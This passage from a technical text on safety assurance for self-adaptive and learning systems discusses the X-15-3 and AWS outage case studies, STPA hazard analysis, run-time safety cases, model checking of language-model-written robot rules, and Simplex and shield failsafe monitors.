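Under either configuration alone, the state spirals in towards its target and the oscillation loses about 10% of its size every second, so each configuration would pass a separate test. But the two spirals are stretched in different directions. If the managing system switches configurations every half second, at the worst points of the spiral, the state moves outward during each interval and its distance from the target triples. After ten switches, or five seconds, the state is about 60,000 times as far from the target as at the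 start.

The managing system can avoid this particular problem by staying in each configuration for at least 11.5 seconds, because the damping then removes more than a switch can add. That minimum depends on the two matrices, so it keeps changing as a learner generates new configurations.

Control theory has good tools for the individual parts of this problem. Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues note that engineers can check stability before the system runs, without measured data, as long as linear theory applies. Switching between the two configurations makes the system nonlinear, even though each configuration is linear on its own. The adaptive gain also makes the system nonlinear, because the equation multiplies $k$ by $x$ and both change.

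### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Of the three built, only the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke apart in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014), a NASA review, describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

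The MH-96 adjusted gains so that the plane would handle in the same way in thin and thick air. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe its rule. A filter picked out the part of the control signal near 0.5 Hz, the frequency at which the designers expected trouble, and the controller compared its size with a fixed threshold:

$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

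Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the control output, $G_f$ the filter and $k_{set}$ the threshold. The controller reduced the gain when the oscillation exceeded the threshold and raised it otherwise. Unlike the rule $dk/dt = \gamma x^2$, this one could lower the gain, so the accident was not a case of simple parameter drift. But the controller was designed to keep the gain close to the edge of instability at all times. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two planes with fixed gains, and the difference was greatest during re-entry.

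Dydek and colleagues reconstruct the accident largely from the transcript of Adams's communication with ground control. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backup systems. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre went further than intended. The plane's heading began to drift, and at the peak altitude of 266,000 feet the plane pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift continued until the plane was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was then upside down in a dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out, which prevented further recovery. Loads reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and the plane broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

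The adaptive controller was therefore one cause among several. It contributed most clearly during the dive, after Adams had recovered from the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, find failures in the electrical power, the flight control and the instruments. They argue that these failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the plane's motion, and also blame design oversights in the interface between pilot and machine. A fixed-gain controller might have let Adams pull out of the dive, but it would not have corrected an instrument or kept the plane on its heading.

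Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They simulated the plane with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one combined pitch and roll surface. The simulated plane drifted in heading, paused near 15 degrees, left its path near peak altitude and went into a spinning dive, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gains. This shows that such a loss would have been enough to produce most of the accident, but not that the loss occurred. They had no recorded flight data, and unlike the real plane, the simulated one did not rock its wings excessively or recover from its spin.

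Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same simulated failure. One feature relevant to learning is how the new controller handles a control surface at its limit. The plane then misses its target motion because the surface can't move any further, and an adaptive rule that treats this error as a sign of wrong gains will make the gains worse. The new controller estimates that part of the error, subtracts it and adapts only to the rest. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers, but a simulation of a single kind of failure can't support that conclusion.

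### Decisions that arrive late

A managing system measures, decides and acts, and conditions change between the measurement and the action. For example, a service might need 10 servers and have 14. Every minute the managing system compares the two numbers and orders the removal of the surplus, but a removal takes three minutes to complete. It orders four removals in the first minute. In the second and third minutes it still counts 14 servers, so it orders four more each time, and the service ends up with 2. Each order was correct for the current count, but the managing system didn't account for the removals already under way.

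Two loops can spoil each other's decisions without any such mistake. Suppose the heater's managing system chooses set 9 for cold, fast water, and a separate water-saving loop halves the flow a few seconds before the gains arrive. At half the flow, the same heating power would eventually warm the water by twice as many degrees. Both loops met their own goals, but neither had a record of the other's planned change.

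The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 involved both kinds of problem. It began in the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes a planner and three enactors. The planner monitors the health and capacity of the machines that receive traffic and regularly draws up a plan listing those machines and the share of traffic each should get. The enactors apply the plans independently, so that the service can survive if one of them fails.

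Before an enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one enactor passed the check and was then unusually delayed, while the planner produced many newer plans. A second enactor applied one of these everywhere and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At that moment the slow enactor, relying on its outdated check, reached the main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now active, and this removed every machine address for the service. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every later plan, so the automation could not repair the fault and people had to correct it by hand.

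AWS describes no learned component in this automation. The root cause was a race condition, a programming error whose effect depends on the order in which two processes finish. Learning systems can have the same problem because time passes between a check and the write that relies on it. This gap is longer in a managing system that spends minutes evaluating options than in one that looks up a rule. The remedy is to repeat the check and perform the write in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Approvals that expire, which belong with failsafe monitors, also shorten the gap.

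AWS restored the addresses within about two and a half hours, but disruption continued until the following afternoon, partly because of another pair of loops. One system, which passes network settings to newly launched machines, had fallen behind. A second system checks the health of machines behind the load balancers and removes unhealthy ones. It brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines failed their checks. The results alternated between failure and success, so the second system kept removing machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole zones and took more working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the automatic switching.

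One of the changes AWS lists is a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger such a switch. In the example with 14 servers, a limit of one removal every three minutes would have had the same effect. The managing system would have counted each removal before ordering the next.

### Searching for hazards in advance

Engineers have long searched for hazards by asking how each component can fail, for example whether a valve could stick, a memory cell flip or a wire break. But in the AWS outage and the example of the two loops on the heater, every component worked as designed. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, add that analysts using most earlier methods for self-adaptive systems look for causes only in the managed system and assume that the managing system carries out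 its adaptations faithfully.

Their alternative builds on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them. Next, they draw the system as a set of controllers, with the actions each controller can take and the feedback it receives. They then check whether each control action could cause a hazard if a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur.

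For a self-adaptive system, the monitor, analyser, planner and executor all count as controllers, and their shared knowledge counts as their model of the world, which may be wrong. Diemert and Weber also ask analysts to sort each adaptation by what engineers can show about it in advance, because this determines which questions to ask. If the options come from a fixed safe list, analysts ask whether the managing system could apply an option not on the list, perhaps because the stored list is corrupt. If the system generates options while it runs, they also ask whether a fallback could come late or not at all. Measurement can also be dangerous, because a component that reads data from a controller too often can take up processor time the controller needs for a critical task.

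The water heater has one hazard, excessive temperature. Its managing system picks from prepared gain sets whose safety depends on the inflow. Applying the STPA questions to a single action, the installation of a new gain set, might give the following (the entries are illustrations, not Diemert and Weber's own list):

| Question | Unsafe action on the heater |
|---|---|
| Takes the action | The executor installs set 9 while the inflow is slow and warm. |
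| Fails to take it | The executor leaves set 9 in place after the inflow has warmed up. |
| Takes it too late | The executor installs set 9 after the flow has dropped. |
| Stops too soon | The executor writes two of the three new gains and then stops. |

One of the unsafe actions Diemert and Weber identified is the monitor updating the inflow data late. Suppose the flow slows and the water warms to 10 °C, but the knowledge base still holds the morning's reading of fast water at 1 °C. Based on that reading, the analyser finds that the conditions for set 9 hold, the planner selects it and the executor installs it. Someone then raises the setpoint, and the outflow stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds. Engineers could derive testable requirements from this scenario, such as refusing to adapt on readings older than a stated age and reading the flow again immediately before writing the gains.

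Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions for the heater and wrote 12 scenarios and 15 mitigations. They found 29 unsafe control actions for DeltaIoT, the sensor network, where the hazards are missing or inaccurate reports to security staff. In one DeltaIoT scenario, radio interference cuts off some sensors and the adaptation goals conflict. The planner finds no option that satisfies all the goals, so it produces no plan, and the guards never hear of an incident. For an underwater vehicle, they found 45 unsafe control actions, including setting a speed too high for a sensor that had slowed down.

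The method produces many candidates, but these counts don't show whether it finds the important ones. Diemert and Weber did all three analyses themselves, and they did not test whether other analysts would reach the same results or whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA. The questions work well for late and stale decisions because an analyst has to ask about lateness for every action. They work less well for parameter drift, since an analyst who considers one gain increase at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and still has to analyze the whole loop mathematically. The analysis is also done before release, using a fixed diagram of controllers that could become obsolete if the software rewrites its own adaptation logic.

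*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the search into the running system and includes deliberate attacks. A fault tree starts from a hazard and branches down to the events that could cause it. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. An attack-fault tree joins the two wherever a successful attack causes a fault. The paper's example is a drone that could fly into a person. In the simplest version of the tree, this can happen because a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7) or because the drone is out of control. Loss of control can come from a miscalculation (0.2) or from lost messages (0.5). An attacker can cause the lost messages by flooding the drone's network with traffic.

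The numbers are illustrative and far too high for any real drone. If the events are independent, the probability of losing control is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and the probability of the hazard is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. If an adaptation switches to a better protected channel and reduces the probability of lost messages to 0.1, the probability of the hazard falls only to 0.78, because the damaged rotor accounts for most of it. These figures are a reason for the planner to land the drone instead of changing the channel.

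Drawing combined fault and attack trees by hand for a realistic system takes too long and is error-prone. The toolchain by Pekaric and colleagues lets safety experts write fault trees and security experts write attack trees separately, then combines them according to the hardware and software in use and the data flows between the parts. A model checker calculates the risk of each hazard and stores it in the MAPE-K loop's knowledge, where the planner can use it, for instance to abort a mission and fly the drone home. Because this happens at run time, the calculated risk can change even if the drone does not, for example when someone publishes a new vulnerability in one of its components. Pekaric and colleagues report that generating the trees is fast enough for use in a running system.

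The probability of an attack comes from a public scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. The score covers attacks anywhere, so it may be little help in judging who wants to attack a particular drone. The trees represent which components are active and how they are connected, but not the system's state. All ten of the water heater's gain sets, including the one that scalds someone, would therefore produce the same tree and the same calculated risk.

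## What can be shown about an adaptation before it is applied?

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. It often takes the form of a tree. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example for a heating system. The top claim is that the software is safe at all times. Three narrower claims support it: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. The evidence for these is a simulation, a set of tests and a formal proof.

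Engineers normally finish a safety case before release, so if the software later changes its own configuration, the case may describe one that is no longer running. How much this matters depends on what engineers already knew about the new configuration. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types according to that knowledge.

### Four types of adaptation

A Type 0 adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. For example, a parcel robot's voice interface can adjust to a local accent without changing how the robot steers. The safety case must include an argument that the adaptation cannot interfere with the safety functions, perhaps because the two run on separate computers and networks. The water heater's gain changes become Type 0 if an independent monitor shuts the heater off in time whenever the water gets too hot, because safety then depends on the monitor.

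A Type I adaptation affects safety, but engineers defined every option before release and showed each one to be safe across the whole operational domain. Switching the heater among its ten gain sets is a Type I adaptation once analysis and simulation have shown that none of them overheats the water. In the safety case, engineers must argue that the managing system can install only these ten sets, that each is safe for every inflow in the domain, and that switching between sets is safe, including during any brief mixture of old and new gains.

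In a Type II adaptation, engineers also define the options in advance, but each option is safe only under stated conditions. The heater's set 9, for example, requires fast inflow below 2 °C. Part of the safety case is fixed and resembles the Type I case. The managing system rewrites the rest with every change. When it installs set 9, it adds the two conditions and the measurements showing that they hold. The case must also include an argument that the system handles a breach safely, or that a breach is improbable enough to accept. An operator should be able to look up which conditions currently apply.

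Diemert and Weber also require each Type II adaptation to tighten the conditions. Taken literally, this rules out returning from set 9 to the cautious first set when the water warms up in spring, which is the obvious thing to do. Allowing the return would mean either treating it as part of the system's response to a breach or changing the criterion.

A Type III adaptation uses options that nobody defined before release, so the managing system must assess each option as it arises. For the heater with a neural network as its controller, the managing system does this by running the suite of simulations, and it stores the results in the safety case. The fixed part of the case must contain arguments that the assessment procedure is suitable despite its limits, that the system never installs a candidate it has found unsafe, that the installation itself is safe, and that the evidence from before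 release shows the whole arrangement to be reasonably safe.

The case must also show that the system responds to warning signs, which safety engineers call safety performance indicators, after a change. The heater's indicator is how long the outflow stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the managing system resets the controller. The indicator is crude, because a setpoint of 87 °C would trigger the reset even under perfect control.

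Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators could use the types as a measure of uncertainty alongside existing risk classes. Some legal duties already depend on whether a developer determined a change in advance.

### Why learning leads towards Type III

A learner that only picks from a list of options proven before release remains Type I. But that list contains only what engineers foresaw, and they often add learning because they could not foresee enough. If all ten gain sets work badly in some town, the natural improvement is to let the learner compute an eleventh.

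It is also hard to list every possible version of a learned controller. An engineer who tries 20 values for each of the heater's three gains has 8,000 combinations to test, which is feasible in simulation. But a small neural network with 200 weights, each limited to two values, has about $10^{60}$ versions.

Moving to Type III means losing evidence about the whole operational domain, because a suite of simulations only samples it. Suppose a network passes all 300 scenarios in a suite, drawn independently from the conditions in which the heater will operate. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 1%. If people raise the setpoint twice a day, a 1% failure rate means about seven dangerous increases a year.

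Generating candidates repeatedly weakens the evidence further. Suppose nine out of ten candidate networks are unsafe, and the suite catches 98% of the unsafe ones and passes every safe one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 18 unsafe networks and 100 safe ones pass, so about 15% of the networks the heater installs are unsafe. The heater's owner needs to know this percentage, rather than the share of unsafe candidates the suite catches.

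*Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems*, a research roadmap by de Lemos, Garlan and colleagues, describes a way to keep some freedom without going all the way to Type III. Engineers verify an envelope of safe behaviour before release, and the running system checks only whether its next change stays inside it. For the heater, the envelope could be a range for each gain, much like the fixed interval that projection sets for an adaptive controller. The heater would lose any improvement that needs a gain outside its range. The approach also requires engineers to prove that a whole region is safe, which is much harder for the weights of a neural network than for three gains.

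### Checking a model of the present situation

A managing system can sometimes replace sampling with an exhaustive check. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an outcome, such as reaching a goal without a collision, over every path in a model of the system.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated robot on a grid. The robot must visit three goals in order while an obstacle moves along a fixed route. Each time the robot moves, it goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to either side with probability 0.15 each. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. Each state records the robot's cell, the goals it has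 reached and the obstacle's position.

Before each run, the managing system builds this model from the map in front of it. It then removes every action that the proposed controller would not permit. For a requirement such as "reach the goal", the model checker gives the goal states the value 1 and all others 0, and then repeatedly updates every other state until the values settle:

$$v(s) = \min_{a \in R(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

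$R(s)$ is the set of actions that the controller permits in state $s$. When the controller permits several actions, the minimum selects the worst one. The value of the starting state is therefore the worst-case probability of meeting the requirement. The managing system accepts the controller only if this probability meets the threshold, and repeats the test for every requirement.

The robot must avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on the way to each goal. Suppose that on one map each risky move has a 0.15 chance of slipping into the obstacle, and other moves are harmless. A route with one risky move avoids the obstacle with probability 0.85, a route with two with probability $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, and a route with three with probability 0.61. If the controller permits both a detour with one risky move and a shortcut with three, its worst case is 0.61 and the managing system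 rejects the controller. Without the shortcut, the worst case is 0.85 and the controller passes.

The values converge only gradually, so the checker stops with a lower and an upper bound on the true value. Arya and colleagues accept a controller only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. If the threshold falls between the bounds, the system switches to another calculation method.

### Rule lists written by language models

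Arya and colleagues use the check to decide whether a robot may follow rules written by a language model. Each controller is an ordered list of rules. One rule permits any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal, avoids walls and obstacles, and carries no risk of the robot slipping onto the obstacle's route. The robot follows the first rule that permits any move, and if that rule permits several, it chooses among them by a fixed order of preference. The rules use features such as "closer" and "risky" instead of particular cells, and the language model may not write any number except 0 and 1, so the same list can apply to maps of different sizes.

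The managing system keeps a library of lists. Before each run, it checks the current list on the new map and keeps it if it passes. If the current list fails, the managing system checks the others and switches to the one with the best margin, if that list passes. If none passes, it requests a new list from a language model, using the model checker's results as feedback. One early list had a probability of only 0.187 of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal. The feedback identified the state where many of the failing runs went wrong, the rule that applied there and the risk of each possible move. In its next answer, the language model excluded risky moves from that rule. A separate program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two.

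In an illustrative case in the paper, the current list reaches the second goal before the third on a new map with a worst-case probability of 0.793, below the threshold of 0.8. No other list in the library meets the threshold, so the managing system requests a new one that must work on this map and on the three small maps for which the language model wrote the old list. The new list has a worst-case probability of 0.822, so the managing system installs it and adds it to the library. In the timed experiments, checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds and generating a new one took 808 seconds. At that speed, the robot would wait more than 13 minutes for about three more successful runs in a hundred in the worst case.

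In the main experiment, the language models wrote their lists for maps no larger than 11 × 11 cells, and the researchers checked the lists on unseen maps of up to 20 × 20. Some maps had obstacles in random places, and others belonged to families with a common layout, such as rooms joined by doors. The table shows the share of unseen maps on which each kind of controller met every requirement.

| Controller | Random maps | Map families |
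|---|---|---|
| Rules by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rules by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rules by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees using the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees using raw positions | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of about 90%, against at most 77% for the alternatives, is for Claude Haiku 5.5. The other two language models also beat every alternative, though GPT-6 Luna's margin was much smaller on the map families. Only part of this advantage comes from the language models. The researchers wrote the features by hand, and on random maps these features account for more than half of the gap between Claude's rules and the decision trees that use raw positions. The checker also contributed a lot, since Claude's first answers, without feedback or repair, passed on 76% of the random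 maps and 43% of the family maps.

Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than the conventional method of calculating a new controller for each map. However, generating a list took longer than calculating a controller for one map, so it saves time only if the robot uses the list on about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14. In 36 runs whose order the researchers chose by hand, the stored lists handled 30 or 31, depending on the starting library. Generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35.

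No controller passed on long games of Pac-Man. At a game length of 50, the requirement allowed a probability of being caught only 0.009 above the lowest achievable. In a separate series of shorter games, the managing system failed in all 13 attempts to generate a list that would pass, and it postponed all 13 games. The check kept unverified controllers from being used, but a robot that keeps postponing its work doesn't get it done.

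In Diemert and Weber's scheme, generating a list at run time is a Type III adaptation. The model check covers every path in the model, which the heater's simulation suite does not. Doubts remain about the model itself and the requirements.

### What the guarantee depends on

The new list in the illustrative case fails in 17.8% of runs, and the threshold allows 20%. Suppose the robot actually slips to each side with probability 0.17 instead of 0.15. If failures rise in proportion, the list succeeds with probability 0.798 and no longer meets the requirement, though the managing system has just verified it. If the slip probability were instead 0.14, the rejected list would have succeeded with probability of about 0.807, and the 13-minute wait would have been unnecessary.

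The robot needs a record of about 1,200 moves on the same kind of floor to estimate a slip rate of 15% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Until it has that record, the managing system could run the check across the plausible range of slip rates and accept only lists that pass at every rate in that range. It would then reject more lists, including the one with 0.822. Arya and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the model is exact, and they plan to check stored lists against models updated from run-time data.

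Model size is another limit. A map of 400 cells with three goals and one obstacle that can be in ten places has up to 32,000 states. Each additional obstacle that moves independently among ten places multiplies this by ten, so four more raise the maximum to 320 million. Removing the actions that a controller does not permit helps considerably. For Pac-Man games of length 100, the full model was too large to build, but the model restricted to one list's actions had 14.1 million states and was small enough to check. When even the restricted model is too large, the managing system can simulate it many times instead, as the sensor network's managing system did. This gives an estimate with a margin of error rather than an exhaustive check.

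Even with a perfect model, a model checker cannot find a requirement that people left out, because it only calculates the probabilities that someone has asked for. The robot must avoid the obstacle with probability 0.7 on the way to each of three goals, but no requirement limits collisions over the whole run. If collisions on the three legs are independent, a list can pass and still have at least one collision in 66% of its runs, since $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.66$. The heater's requirements have a similar gap. Water at 70 °C can scald a hand within seconds, but a controller that delivers it passes every test against the 90 °C limit.

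### Safety cases completed at run time

The evidence that the managing system produces while running must be recorded where people can examine it. ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, puts this evidence into a safety case that engineers partly complete before release and the software completes after each adaptation.

The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. Among the configurations that satisfy both requirements, it should choose the one with the best balance between energy and speed. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it must stop.

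Before release, engineers model the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as interacting machines with clocks. They use a model checker to show that the machines never block one another, that every analysis ends, that the executor eventually carries out every plan, and that the vehicle always selects zero speed when the two seconds run out. These results go into the safety case. The requirements on measurements and energy stay as placeholders, because they depend on how well the sensors work during the mission.

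In one simulated mission, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on. Sensor 3 then slows from four measurements per second to one. With the old configuration, the vehicle would now get only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The analyser updates its model and checks 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds). It discards those that break a requirement and picks the best of the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The planner switches sensor 1 on before it switches sensor 3 off, and changes the speed last. The software then fills the placeholders in the safety case with the results for the new configuration and stores this version. An auditor can later look up why the vehicle was using those two sensors at that moment.

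The check took less than 1.5 seconds, within the two-second limit, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors at the same 21 speeds give 1,323 configurations. Checking them all at 10 milliseconds each would take 13 seconds, and the vehicle would stop after every change. Calinescu and colleagues consider the method suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They report that storing recent results and checking likely future configurations ahead of time made the checks on a variant of the vehicle more than ten times faster in many scenarios.

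ENTRUST offers little protection against a wrong model or a missing requirement. The analyser uses the same model to choose a configuration and to produce the evidence for it, so an error in the model leads to a bad choice and a safety case that supports it. The method also assumes that the requirements and the managed system are correct, and it relies on ordinary safety work to support the claim that engineers have identified the relevant ways the system can fail. For example, stopping the vehicle is unsafe where a current can carry it onto rocks, but none of its requirements mentions currents. The evaluation covered this simulated vehicle and a prototype currency-trading system, and no regulator has assessed the resulting safety cases.

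A safety case can also trigger adaptation. Diemert and Weber describe AC-ROS, a system for robots by Betty Cheng and colleagues, in which the evidence at the bottom of the safety case's tree is a set of conditions the robot can measure. The managing system keeps checking these conditions and, when the argument no longer holds, switches the robot to another mode from a list engineers prepared in advance. AC-ROS reacts after a safety case has failed, whereas ENTRUST tries to establish the new safety case before making a change.

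The roadmap by de Lemos and colleagues calls for more than either system provides. It proposes "perpetual assurances", a process in which people and software both contribute evidence for as long as the system is in use. The software should keep measuring its own sources of uncertainty, including simplifying assumptions, outdated models, and learning. It should also supply evidence about the assurance mechanisms themselves. The robot would need to track the slip rate as well as use it, and report when the record is too short to support a threshold of 0.8.

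### Tests that change with the system

A fixed set of tests loses value when a learner trains against it. If the heater's managing system keeps adjusting networks until one passes the same 300 simulations, it will eventually find networks that handle those 300 situations and little else. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the tests should adapt too, in competition with the system, an approach it calls scenario coevolution. When the heater has learned to cope with cold, fast water, a search looks for a harder situation, such as a flow that drops halfway through a setpoint increase. The system trains on that, and the search continues.

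In their scheme, a scenario records a situation, the system's behaviour in it, whether it met the goal, and a score. Developers are meant to keep the old scenarios and rerun them on each new version, so that the system does not lose abilities. The formal definition requires less. Under it, a new suite is at least as hard as an old one if every old scenario has a counterpart in the new suite that scores at least as high and meets the goal wherever the old one did. The counterpart does not have to involve the same situation, so a single scenario that met its goal with a high enough score would count as at least as hard as a suite of a hundred. Developers should therefore also require that the old situations remain.

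Searching for hard cases helps find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will occur because the cases no longer represent ordinary use. Gabor and colleagues recommend keeping the final tests as separate as possible from those the system has trained against. Arya and colleagues did something similar with their rule lists, developing their method while looking at one group of maps and reporting the main results on another. On the grid maps, average coverage differed by at most 6.6 percentage points between the two groups, so their tuning probably did not inflate the results much. A heater that keeps learning after release would need new final tests for each round, and independent data are usually scarce.

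Gabor and colleagues ran no experiments and leave open whether the process is practical. They also propose gradually reducing how much the system may adapt, which they call "cooling down". A system may change a great deal during development, less during installation and even less in use, so that learning does not accidentally undo decisions the developers had approved. If the limits are tight enough for engineers to verify everything inside them, a Type III system becomes Type I. If a heater's adaptation has been limited in this way in a northern town and the heater then moves south, it will need a large change again, and under this proposal a person would have to review that change first.

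## How do failsafe monitors work, and where do they fail?

A model checker can approve a bad option because its model of the situation is slightly wrong or because nobody wrote down the requirement that mattered. A failsafe monitor is a second, separate defence against such mistakes. It watches the running system for danger and, when it detects any, passes control to a fallback, a simpler or earlier behaviour that engineers trust more than the learned one. The monitor can work without information about how the learner makes its decisions, but it must detect the danger while the fallback can still deal with it.

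### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind, Simplex, comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) explain in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* that its purpose was to let engineers change control software safely while it runs. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the plant, a simple verified controller stands by, and a switch selects which one is in control. Lui Sha, a member of that group, generalised the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Simplex appeals for learning systems because engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the switch, which stay the same however much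 the learned controller changes.

The switch is easy to build when the software only has to compute an answer. A program can let an untrusted routine sort a list, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and sort the original list again with a slow, verified method if the check fails. It also needs a time limit in case the untrusted routine never finishes. A water heater can't work this way, because by the time a check finds that the controller has overheated the water, the water is already hot. The switch has to act earlier. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe, and let $\tau$ be the time the switch needs to react. The learned controller may stay in charge in state $x$ only if

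$$R_\tau(x) \subseteq S$$

where $R_\tau(x)$ contains every state the plant could reach within $\tau$ seconds, whatever the learned controller does.

For the heater, suppose the fallback turns the heating element off and, once the water has cooled, continues with the cautious first set of gains. The following numbers are invented. At full power, the water warms by at most $r = 1.5$ °C per second. The reaction time is $\tau = 2$ seconds: up to one second for the age of the temperature reading, and one for the monitor to cut the power. The element stays hot for a while afterwards and can warm the water by another $h = 2$ °C. The thermometer may read up to $e = 0.5$ °C too low. If the reading is $T$, the water can therefore reach $T + e + r\tau + h$ before the fallback takes effect. To keep it from passing 90 °C, the learned controller may stay in charge only while

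$$T \le 90 - e - r\tau - h = 90 - 0.5 - 3 - 2 = 84.5$$

Every extra second of reaction time lowers this limit by 1.5 °C.

A limit of 84.5 °C rules out a setpoint of 85 °C, because the monitor would take over just before the water got there. The limit is this low because the learned controller might switch to full power at any moment. Hardware that restricts how quickly the power can rise would help. Suppose the water is warming at only $\rho = 0.2$ °C per second, and this rate can grow by at most $s = 0.3$ °C per second each second. In two seconds, the water then warms by at most

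$$\rho\tau + \frac{s\tau^2}{2} = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 \text{ °C}$$

The heating rate is at most 0.8 °C per second, so the element also stores less heat, enough to warm the water by about 1.1 °C. The limit rises to 87.4 °C, and the learned controller can hold the water at 85 °C as long as it reduces the heating as the temperature rises. The managing system must not be able to change the restriction.

This guarantee holds for any learned controller, but only on this heater. If a plumber installs a 50% more powerful element, the heating rate and the stored heat both rise by half. The monitor would still cut the power at 84.5 °C, and the water could then reach 92.5 °C.

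Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar arrangement for networked systems in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*. The learner trains in the live system, and a simple policy known to be safe takes over if the system enters an unsafe region. This allows trial and error on real traffic, provided the designers define the unsafe region so that the simple policy takes over early enough to recover.

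### Shields that filter single actions

Simplex replaces the whole controller, while a shield keeps the learner running and replaces only the individual actions that fail a safety test. On the heater, a shield could block the installation of set 9 unless recent readings show fast inflow colder than 2 °C.

A fixed test is often too strict in easy conditions or too lax in hard ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, ties the test to a safety budget for the whole run. Each action has an estimated safety cost, which in a driving simulation rises as the car gets too close to others. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, with $R_t$ of the budget left, the shield permits actions whose cost is at most

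$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t}\; g$$

where $g$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. (In this formula, $\tau_t$ is a cost limit and has nothing to do with reaction time.) With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.10 in light traffic. If the car has spent 7 units after 40 steps, 3 units remain for 60 steps and the limit drops to 0.05. A factor of 0.5 for dense traffic halves it again. When the learner proposes an action above the limit, the shield substitutes the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

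Across four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The comparison was with no shield, so it doesn't show how much the moving limit adds over a fixed one. The accompanying proof assumes that every situation offers at least one action within the limit. That assumption is most likely to fail in dense traffic, where the limit is tighter and the available actions are more likely to all be risky.

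A shield also affects what the learner learns. Suppose the learner proposes a dangerous action, the shield substitutes a safe one, and the software credits the good outcome to the original proposal. The learner then rates the dangerous action highly and depends on the shield to keep blocking it. The software should credit the outcome to the action the system actually took.

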